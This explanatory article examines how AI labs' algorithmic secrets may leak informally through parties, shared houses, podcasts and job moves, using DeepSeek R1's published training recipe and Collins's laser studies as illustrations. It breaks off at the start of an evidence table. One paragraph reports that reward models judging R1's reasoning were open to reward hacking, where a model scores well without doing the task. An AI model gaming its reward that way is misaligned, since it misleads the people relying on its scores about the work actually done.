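# How AI research secrets leak through conversation, social networks and the press

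## What AI research insights are and how they leave a company by word of mouth

A small number of companies, called *frontier labs*, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, an online tracker of the industry, also credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the world's most powerful systems. These labs now keep many of their methods secret from one another, but their researchers go to the same conferences, and some share friends or a home with people who work for a competitor. Some of what they know can get out that way. How much gets out, and how much it matters, depends a good deal on the kind of knowledge.

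### Weights, insights and secrets

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of numbers called *model weights*. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model answers. A hobbyist who wants to run a free model on a laptop has to download its weights first, and a thief with a copy of the weights and enough hardware has a working model at once. But nobody can leak weights by talking. The largest models whose size companies have disclosed hold around a trillion of these numbers, according to *Research and Development*, a page of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

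A *research insight* is knowledge of how to build or train a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for much the same thing. Its examples vary greatly in size. One is the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a question can change how a model approaches it, which any ChatGPT user can try. Another is that a lab with a fixed computing budget often does better to train a smaller model on more text. The largest is a custom training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. Knowledge of what failed is also a research insight, since a team that hears about a rival's failed approach can avoid trying it.

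An *algorithmic secret* is a research insight that a lab keeps from its rivals, such as the proportions of code, books and web pages it uses to train its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate what such a secret can be worth with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Someone who had learned of the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

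According to the same report, better algorithms, the combined result of such insights, halved the computing that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year. The figure is an average across the field, including published work, so it doesn't measure the value of any single secret.

*Informal leakage* happens when an algorithmic secret reaches outsiders through talk, messages or the press. Rivals can also get a secret by hiring someone who knows it, by inferring it from published papers, or by stealing files. In January 2026, NDTV reported, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of such theft.

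### From publication to secrecy

Ten years ago there was much less to leak. Technology companies were luring academics with large salaries and, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, a promise that they could keep publishing. They did publish, and CNBC describes them as sharing their breakthroughs openly with peers at rival companies. The best-known result is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer. OpenAI could learn the design from the paper rather than from gossip, and then built its GPT models on it.

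OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and competition to sell AI products intensified. In March 2023 it published a 98-page technical report on its next model, GPT-4. The report left out the model's size and design, the hardware and amount of computing used, how the dataset was made, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* treats this passage as the clearest example of a wider move away from transparency, and Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* notes that the report lists only OpenAI as its author.

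Other labs also became more secretive. Albergotti found that by February 2024 the top firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Google DeepMind introduced stricter vetting of papers in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher from the same report who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

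Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that industry now makes over 90% of notable models, and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. But Daniel Zhang, who manages policy work at Stanford HAI, told Albergotti that the big companies still published plenty of papers, with less information about how the most advanced models work. Leading Chinese companies have embraced open models, and according to a second-hand account on the blog Roughly Daily, a preprint found that firms based in China consistently published more than American ones.

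A researcher at a frontier lab may be free to discuss only some of what they know about a subject, and has to work out which parts in the middle of a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suspect that researchers do not always know which details their employer considers protected.

### Why rivals' staff know one another

The labs stopped publishing their research openly, but their researchers still knew each other from the previous decade. Many came from the same academic field, where, according to NDTV, scientists were used to discussing their work openly. Some had written papers with researchers at other companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, both helped write the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences."

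Others are former colleagues. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier companies as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" that hires from one small pool of researchers. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. After each move, people who used to discuss their technical problems with a colleague can probably still contact that person, who now works for a competitor.

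Some have also shared a home. In 2016 Amodei, then a researcher at Google, lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy with an interest in AI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that To Vima carried, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, visited regularly and had already tried to recruit Amodei. Amodei joined OpenAI that year. Around the end of 2020 he, his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues left, and the split led to Anthropic. In *Inside the AI Era's Favorite Hacker Houses*, McEvoy reports that new shared houses have appeared during the AI boom.

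The one conversation from Delano Avenue that the *Journal* recounts in detail was about whether to warn the public or the government first about what AI might do. Nobody passes on a training method in the *Journal*'s account. Closeness of this kind makes leakage possible, but it doesn't show that any leakage occurred.

### The channels

"Word of mouth" has to include some writing, since much of what people once said across a table they now type into a phone.

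| Channel | Who hears | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Talk at home and at parties | Housemates, partners, guests and anyone in earshot | None, apart from memory |
| Conferences | A room of specialists, rivals' staff among them; in the corridor, one or two people | Slides, posters and sometimes video of the talk; nothing of the corridor |
| Group chats | Every member, including any who have changed employer since they joined | Messages on each member's phone, unless the group deletes them; screenshots |
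| Podcasts and social media posts | Anyone | A dated public recording or post, and often copies after the author removes it |
| The press | A journalist first, then every reader | A published article, often without the source's name |

A secret can pass through several of these in a week, from a dinner to a group chat to a reporter.

The last column of the table shows why leakage is hard to measure. Investigators and historians can find only the cases that leave a record, so any collection of known leaks will include too many articles and posts and too few dinner conversations. People rely on impressions instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, that a spy could "just go to any SF party". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more systematic, consulting twenty specialists in AI research and security in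 and around a San Francisco workshop in May 2025. The participants consistently named human sources as their top concern and included casual conversation, conference presentations and socialising among the major risks. The exercise gathered informed opinion about what could happen and did not count actual leaks.

### Four kinds of disclosure

People let secrets out for different reasons, and a company that wants to prevent it has to know which reason it is dealing with.

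The most innocent way insights leak is through careless talk. For example, a researcher is presenting a poster at a conference when someone asks a friendly question about why the method stops working on larger models, and she answers with findings from the unpublished follow-up. She may not notice that she has revealed anything confidential. Reminders and clearer rules could plausibly help her.

They would help less with an engineer who trades favours. He tells a friend at a rival lab which setting stopped a training run from crashing, because the friend has helped him before and will probably do so again. He knows that the information belongs to his employer but thinks the exchange is worth it. Researchers call this *informal know-how trading*, where know-how means practical knowledge of how to make a process work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary might obtain an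 insight, but they don't list this one separately, perhaps because the friend isn't really an adversary.

People also disclose information deliberately on principle, expecting nothing in return. They may believe that science should be open, or that the public faces a danger it has not heard about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention former employees who share information for ideological reasons. A warning that a lab has skipped its safety tests need not reveal any algorithmic secrets, but a post that explains the lab's training method does, whatever its author's motives.

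In *elicitation*, a collector steers an apparently ordinary conversation, without revealing why, so that the other person volunteers the information the collector wants. To the person talking, it can feel exactly like the chat beside the poster, but the listener came with a list of questions and will write down the answers.

Real cases can be mixtures. A collector may well offer a favour first.

### A four-part test

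When someone alleges that a lab's secret has leaked to a competitor, the allegation bundles together several claims that are better checked one at a time:

1. Was the information secret?
2. Did someone disclose it?
3. Did a rival receive it?
4. Did the rival use it?

An insight fails the first part if another group has already published it or if outsiders can work it out from the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knows that such a model is possible, but they may not be able to tell what trick made its training work. To meet the second part, an insight must be specific. Someone who hears that a company is working on reasoning learns much less than someone who hears which setting made the reasoning work.

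For the third, the information has to reach someone who understands it and can get it to people able to act on it, so the mere presence of a rival's employee in the room is not enough. The fourth is the most demanding. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it, although a recipient without them might still sell it. Use also means that the rival did something because of the leak. Labs often work on the same problems, and another team sometimes makes the same discovery independently within weeks.

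The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. Mara works at Lab A. Over dinner in her shared house, she explains that her team rescued a failing training run by saving the hardest mathematical text for last. About a dozen people at Lab A know this, and nobody has published it. Her listeners are a nurse, a schoolteacher and Tom, who negotiates office leases for Lab B. Tom doesn't know why the order of the text would matter. By the next morning he remembers only that Mara had a good week, and he never mentions the subject at work.

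Five months later Lab B releases a model, and word gets round that its engineers also put the difficult mathematics last. Lab B's records would show that they were testing that order six weeks before Mara mentioned it, but to anyone at Lab A who has heard about the dinner, it seems obvious that the idea came from her. Mara did disclose secret information, but it never reached anyone at Lab B who could use it, and Lab B did not use it.

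Lab A can question Mara and the nurse, which gives it fairly good answers to the first two parts. It cannot read Lab B's records, so for the last two it has only a suspicion and a resemblance between two models. Public allegations of leaks are likely to have the same weakness. A manager who writes rules for staff needs only the first two parts, because Mara broke a confidence whatever Tom did with the information. Someone who wants to know whether dinners like hers change which lab is ahead needs answers to all four.

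## Judging how much of a technique a conversation can pass on

Mara told her housemates that her team had saved the hardest mathematical text for last. She didn't say how much text that was, when in the training it began, or how her colleagues decided which mathematics counted as hard. If an engineer from Lab B had heard this in Tom's place, he would have learned something useful but still had weeks of work ahead. How many weeks depends on how much detail Mara gave and how much he already knew.

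### Five grades of detail

The table grades what Mara might have said, from the vaguest remark to the most detailed. The remarks and numbers are invented.

| Grade | What Mara might say | What it saves a rival | What it leaves to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it works at all | The failing run recovered. | Giving up on similar runs too early | Finding out how |
| General direction | The order of the text made the difference. | Weeks of looking for other causes, such as faulty hardware | Finding an order that helps |
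| List of ingredients | They held back the hardest mathematics and slowed the learning down when it arrived. | Testing most of the other possible orders | Choosing the amounts and the timing |
| Exact settings | It was the last 6% of the training, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. | Many small trial runs | Adjusting the numbers to a different model, and building the software |
| Skill to make it run | Nothing she could fit into a dinner | The failures that taught her team to spot trouble early | Little, if she came and worked there |

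Mara could explain everything above the last row in under a minute. An engineer who heard it would remember for years that the order of the text matters, but he might forget the two numbers before he got home unless she had typed them into a group chat.

More detail isn't always more useful, either. The 6% figure suits Lab A's model and text, so Lab B would probably have to find its own, but the general direction could help Lab B with its next model and later ones.

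### Secrets that fit in a short conversation

In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a short conversation could convey many key algorithmic secrets. He compared AI labs with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to trade on financial markets. Several people had told him that in an hour they could tell a competitor enough to reduce their firm's "alpha", its edge over other traders, to about zero. Yet these firms keep their secrets and stay ahead, which he took as evidence that a company can protect knowledge even when it could be passed on in a conversation.

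He also distinguished between people who know the high-level idea behind a breakthrough and people who need the details of its implementation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a given lab need the details, and he wanted labs to vet and monitor them intensively. In the table's terms, those dozens know the ingredients and the settings, while a larger group knows the direction. Monitoring the dozens doesn't stop someone in the larger group from revealing the direction, which for some insights is most of the value.

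Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar claim at a public event on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He gave no example or calculation. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, but a few lines of code are also about as much as one engineer can explain to another in a casual conversation.

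Both men were arguing for stronger security, and neither named a secret that had leaked through conversation. The trading comparison also has a weakness. A trading firm loses its edge when a competitor starts making the same trades, because the profit came from being the only one to make them. If Lab B learns how Lab A rescued its training run, Lab A loses part of its lead, but its model is still as good as it was. And an hour is enough in Aschenbrenner's example because the competitor is another trading firm, which presumably has nearly everything else already.

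### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people cannot fully put into words and that others learn by working alongside them. If much of AI training depends on it, a short conversation will pass on less than Aschenbrenner and Amodei suggest. The classic study of this problem is about lasers.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got beyond about half that. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose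 because it was easy to tell whether one worked. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Visitors often failed after a single visit and telephoned for more help.

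One reason was that the people with a working laser didn't fully understand it themselves. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to machine them that precisely and couldn't. A British team had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American team had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Once somebody knew that rough electrodes were good enough, they could have explained it in about one sentence. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 here.

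In Collins's study, the technique spread through talk with people who had built the laser, usually with the laser in view, so the study doesn't show that talk is harmless. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed. Similarly, an AI researcher who ran the training herself can answer difficult follow-up questions, but a friend repeating what she told him last week probably can't. A rumour that has passed through several people is likely to have lost the detail that mattered.

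Some of the knowledge that failed to get across was withheld rather than tacit, though. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to show that the work had been done, but never enough to let anyone else repeat it. In person, some scientists answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. This makes it hard to tell how much of the missing knowledge was tacit. Collins also allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without help, and he thought his example unusually favourable to his argument because the field was new and the knowledge was built into physical apparatus.

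In a slower case from Collins's later work, Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. Western scientists did not successfully repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like learning a language or a culture than like passing on separate pieces of information.

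AI research is probably easier to pass on than laser building in one respect, because a learning rate can be copied exactly and code that runs in one data centre can run in another without anyone shaping parts by hand. But someone still has to notice that a training run is going wrong and guess why, which seems closer to the laser builders' skill.

### Reasoning models, from hint to recipe

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model*, which thinks at length before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper on how it trained the model. The settings below come from a later revision of that paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper includes much of what a rival would want to know, so it can illustrate how useful each level of detail would have been to a team that had only seen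 o1. The example is not evidence that anyone leaked anything to DeepSeek.

The first grade became public when o1 went on sale, and the press had already reported on OpenAI projects called Q* and Strawberry.

A hint about the direction would have narrowed the search for a way to train a model to reason. A team might reasonably have started by training the model to imitate worked solutions collected from people, or by training a second neural network to judge each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues did neither for their first model, R1-Zero. They rewarded it for reaching the right final answer in the required format, without prescribing the steps. During training, its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A researcher could say "just reward the right answer" in two seconds, and hearing it could have spared another team the work of collecting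 many worked solutions.

Amodei gave about this much detail when he described reasoning models to an audience in March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he said that the models think through complex questions and then train on their own thoughts, and that OpenAI had been first. He said he would not be too specific about extending the method to other kinds of task. DeepSeek had already published its method by then, so rivals can't have learned much from his outline.

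The recipe is longer, but its central step is simple. For each question the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics, a program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then scores every answer against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that all of them follow the format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. The older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an answer will turn out. The formula removes that need. The formula fits Amodei's description of a few lines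 of code, but it wasn't a secret, because DeepSeek's researchers had already published it.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, including writing and other everyday tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains the order by saying that rewards from a neural network that imitates human preferences are safe to add only once the model's reasoning is solid. Someone who knew the project could describe all of this in five minutes and spare a rival much of the work of finding the sequence.

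Exact settings can take even fewer words to pass on. The clip ratio, for example, limits how strongly a single training step can change the model. Guo and colleagues set it to 10 and call it crucial. A lower value discarded useful training signal, and a higher one could make training unstable. They credit one researcher with proposing a large value and name two others who helped show its importance.

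How useful a number is depends on what the listener has already built. DeepSeek's researchers compared their method with PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO has a setting called lambda, which controls how far it relies on the second model's predictions and how far on the final result. At 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method, but at 1.0 it came close. A team already running PPO could have used the remark "set lambda to one" the same afternoon, while a team without a training system could have done nothing with it.

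A rival who heard about the technique in conversation would also have had a great deal left to build. R1 started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). DeepSeek collected tens of thousands of problems with checkable answers. It had to create its own tests for more than 7,600 competition programming problems, because the original tests weren't public, and it wrote software to run the answering, checking and training together efficiently. Three researchers oversaw the final phase of training and monitored how it behaved. Their experience of what to look for would have been the hardest part for a listener to acquire.

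The resemblance between o1 and R1 has several possible explanations that don't involve conversation. DeepSeek could study o1 as a product, and it had its own training algorithm. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that some web pages in their base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include such material on purpose.

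### The value of knowing what failed

Guo and colleagues report that neural networks that judged the model's reasoning were open to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Rewarding human preferences for too long could cause the same problem, so they used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. They also had to make the model's word choice less random in that round, because the earlier setting produced incoherent text.

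Each of these warnings fits in a sentence, and a rival needs little skill to benefit from one. It is also almost impossible for Lab A to tell from outside that a rival has benefited, so it may never suspect the leak. A copied technique may make the rival's model behave in a familiar way, but a dead end that the rival avoided leaves no trace in the product.

But reports of failure can mislead. A team that tried PPO with lambda at 0.95 and gave up could honestly tell its friends that PPO doesn't work for long reasoning. The friends would then drop a method that needed one number changed. A useful report of a failure has to include the method, scale and settings, which people rarely go into at a party.

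Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness essay describes a wartime case in which a workable material was wrongly rejected. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi made measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons in a chain reaction without absorbing too many of them. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that it was unsuitable, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake ultimately doomed the German bomb effort, though that is a large claim to rest on one measurement. Still, one sentence telling the German physicists Fermi's result would have given them a reason to check Bothe's.

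## Weighing the claim that secrets circulate at San Francisco parties and shared houses

A researcher can give a rival lab a direction or warn it off a dead end in a single sentence. How much leaks this way depends on how often researchers say such things to people from other labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought they did so constantly. He wrote in Situational Awareness that nobody needed a dramatic espionage operation to steal the labs' secrets: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows."

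### Aschenbrenner's claim and its deadline

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that the labs did almost nothing to vet them or to limit what each person knew, and that people "gabber" at parties. He valued the secrets highly, estimating that better algorithms made computing about three times as effective each year, so that a two-year lead in algorithms was worth a computing cluster ten times the size. He also estimated that American export controls on Nvidia's chips might triple China's computing costs, and that the labs were leaking secrets worth the same factor of three.

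He then predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until it dismissed him that spring, so he had seen a lab's security from the inside. He was also starting a firm to invest in AGI, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Such an investor gains if people believe AGI is close and valuable, but it's harder to see what he would gain from the remark about parties.

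Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) dates the essays to 4 June 2024, so the 24 months ended in June 2026. During that time DeepSeek released R1, four months after OpenAI's o1. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel recounted OpenAI's claim to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. By early 2026 several other Chinese companies had strong models too, although in the podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still rated the American ones higher.

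These facts don't show whether the forecast came true. Aschenbrenner didn't list the breakthroughs he had in mind, so nobody can check whether they leaked. A lab that lost one might not know, and whoever got it would have good reason to keep quiet. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. If he was right, a four-month gap suggests a leak, but he may have been wrong, since DeepSeek could have caught up without a leak.

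The forecast is also vaguer than it looks. Aschenbrenner wrote elsewhere in the same essay that the leak "may well" happen without better security. Labs did tighten their security, so if the forecast fails, he could say his warning helped prevent the leak. The forecast also covers every route, including hacking and bribery, so even if a Chinese lab did obtain a key breakthrough by June 2026, that wouldn't by itself show that anyone had talked at a party.

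### What others in the industry say

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, went further. In a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, he wrote that he assumed "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. The passage contains no actual case. He was also thinking of theft rather than talk, and suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. If Andreessen was right, leaks at parties hardly matter, because China would already have most of what a spy could learn there.

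Dylan Patel and Nathan Lambert described something closer to gossip on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models, data and code. He said that code and data are hard to take but ideas are easy, mainly because companies hire each other's researchers. He gave the example of someone who joined Meta after helping Google's Gemini model handle a million tokens of text at once. According to Lambert, everyone was now saying that Meta's next model would do the same. Patel agreed that ideas get around. He said people discuss them at places like "a house party in San Francisco", and also mentioned job changes and the "mythical honeypot", a spy who seduces a researcher.

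Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and advises top labs and hedge funds, according to Latent Space. His job involves both knowing what people in the industry are saying and appearing to know it. In the same conversation, he repeated a San Francisco rumour that Anthropic had a better model than o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and was holding it back. If the rumour was true, a rival could learn from it that something had worked at Anthropic, but not how.

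In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked the podcast's two hosts how knowledge gets out of labs that no longer publish it. Shawn Wang, who runs the company smol.ai, answered, "Yeah, honestly, just San Francisco parties." He said people talk because they studied or worked together. But he spent most of his answer on people who leave their jobs, and added that California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Wang wasn't repeating Aschenbrenner. The interview came out two months after Aschenbrenner's essays, but it was recorded before them, because the speakers were still waiting for Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

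Wang also gave an example of a leak. OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's design, but the programmer George Hotz had described it on Wang's podcast as a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Researchers had already published the technique, so a rival who believed Hotz learned which known method OpenAI had chosen, which could save months of doubt about whether it was worth trying at that scale. Wang still said that nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's size, although his co-host, Alessio Fanelli, soon used figures like Hotz's to calculate how many chips the model would need.

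Fanelli, who runs a venture capital firm, doubted that knowing a direction was enough. He said a company also needs engineers who can run the hardware, and someone with a unique idea may have nobody to implement it. He compared two groups of people who had left large labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but at the time of the interview he judged that Claude had only reached the level of GPT-3.5. Mistral's team included some of the researchers behind Meta's Llama, and he judged that its model was better than Llama for its size. If people who take everything they know to a new job get such different results, a remark at a party probably gives most listeners much less. But his Anthropic example could also suggest that conversation matters, because the founders' knowledge was going out of date and friends still at OpenAI could have updated them.

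By 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes books that teach readers to build language models, was making the broadest claim, that no company would have technology that others lacked. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this was mainly because researchers keep changing jobs, and he expected money and hardware to separate the companies instead. Lambert agreed that ideas flow fairly freely. Raschka has a mild stake in the claim, since his books are worth more if outsiders can learn the methods that matter. But he didn't mention parties, and this reference doesn't count job changes as informal leakage.

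Several of these witnesses also know one another. Schneider introduced Latent Space by saying that he and Dylan Patel both considered it perhaps the best AI podcast, and Patel was later a guest on it. So when the witnesses agree, they may partly be repeating what they have heard from each other, possibly at the same parties. Their accounts are better evidence that people discuss ideas than that anyone can pick up key secrets, because none of them described a rival learning a secret method at a party and then using it.

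### Signs that some secrets hold

Some remarks by the same people count against the claim. In 2025 Lambert said that American frontier labs had been using reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the approach at the centre of R1, for several years without sharing every detail. If he was right, the labs kept at least some of the details out of the academic literature during years when their staff were going to parties. The details may still have passed between labs, since he said that more than one was using the approach.

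A year later he mentioned that GPT-5.2 had improved from around 30% to around 70% on tests of handling long texts, in what was supposed to be a minor update. Many people wondered whether OpenAI had found a new algorithm. They would have had little need to wonder if anyone could find out at a party. Wang also complained in the ChinaTalk interview that outsiders knew "less and less" about the big labs. These are outsiders' impressions, though, and an engineer at a rival lab may hear more.

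OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims, including "his characterizations of our security", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a reprint of a 2024 *New York Times* report. She didn't address parties. OpenAI would probably say the same whether or not its staff were indiscreet, so its denial is weak evidence on that point.

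In the incident behind the dispute, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Times* that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff about the breach that April but didn't inform the FBI. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting privately and had no links to any foreign state. The stolen discussions were shop talk too, but they were in writing on a company system, and OpenAI discovered the theft. If the employees had said the same things at someone's home, there would have been no break-in for the company to discover.

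### The shared houses

The evidence that researchers have lived with people from other organisations is much better, because some of them put it in writing at the time. Open Philanthropy (2017), the funder that Holden Karnofsky then ran, explained why it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was about to join OpenAI's board and planned to visit the company roughly once a week, so he would officially hear a good deal about its work. Open Philanthropy also listed existing informal relationships as something that would help the two organisations communicate.

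As Open Philanthropy described it, that household contained two colleagues and a funder. Competitors had mixed a year earlier, on Delano Avenue, when Amodei worked at Google and Greg Brockman used to visit from OpenAI. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* told that story in March 2026, ten years later, based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to their leaders. When Amodei moved to OpenAI later in 2016, he probably took far more of Google's know-how with him than he could have passed on in an evening.

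There was also less to keep secret in those years. Open Philanthropy named Vicarious as a company that was unusually quiet about its research, and remarked that OpenAI and DeepMind both made substantially more public. A visitor to Delano Avenue could have read much of the interesting work online.

In June 2025, after the labs had become secretive, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that rival researchers had lived in the same San Francisco group houses and discussed papers there that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. According to the excerpt in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, researchers whom Meta was trying to recruit were also privately comparing gossip about the company's chances. But the same excerpt describes the best researchers' "tribal knowledge" as almost impossible to replicate, so the *Journal* wasn't suggesting that a housemate could simply pick it up.

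A researcher's opinion of a published paper may depend on something secret. Suppose two housemates who work at rival labs are discussing a new paper on getting models to reason in fewer words. One of them has tried the method at work and says not to bother. She has told a rival about a failed experiment, and she may think she was only discussing a paper.

### A dinner in May 2025

*Dwarkesh Patel dinner party* (Liu, 2025) records scraps of conversation from a San Francisco dinner hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is a different person from Dylan Patel. Dwarkesh Patel has introduced two Anthropic researchers as his friends on the Dwarkesh Podcast, so his circle includes people from frontier labs, but Liu doesn't say where the guests at this dinner worked.

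Much of the talk had nothing to do with AI. Guests discussed *Anna Karenina*, the price of solar panels and old Nintendo consoles. The technical talk was largely about published methods. One guest repeated Claude's explanation of how DeepSeek's models save memory on long texts, and the others at the table told him it was wrong. Someone else recalled that R1 needs about 70 kilobytes of memory for each token it has read, compared with about 5 megabytes for GPT-3.

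A guest asked why the big companies weren't offering *continual learning*, in which a model goes on learning from its users after release. Anyone with inside knowledge could have let something slip in answering. In the reply that Liu recorded, the speaker began with "Well I don't know" and then estimated that such a service would cost an extra $20 to $100 a month for each user.

Another guest suggested a way to do it almost for free. The company would make random changes to the model, let users vote on the answers and keep the changes that won. Liu didn't understand the explanation of how to make this efficient, but remembered the basic idea well enough to check it afterwards. In a model with *d* adjustable numbers, a random change typically makes only about 1/√*d* as much progress as a change of the same size in the best direction. With a billion numbers, that is about 1/30,000 as much progress,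 while testing a random change takes two-thirds as much computing as a proper training step. Liu concluded that ordinary training was much better except in a very unusual case. As far as Liu's account shows, nobody leaked anything, but the episode shows that a guest can understand only part of a technical explanation and still remember enough to work on.

The closest thing to company information in Liu's account is a story about an office fridge with yogurts that contained 200 milligrams of caffeine each. Liu replaced the employer's name with "[big company]". A guest who withholds a name from such a minor story would presumably also leave out a training method, so the account can't show that nobody mentioned one.

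### The evidence under the four-part test

| Item | Was it secret? | Did someone disclose it? | Did a rival receive it? | Did the rival use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner on parties | Yes, he says, but he names no example | Yes, he says | He forecast that China would | Unknown |
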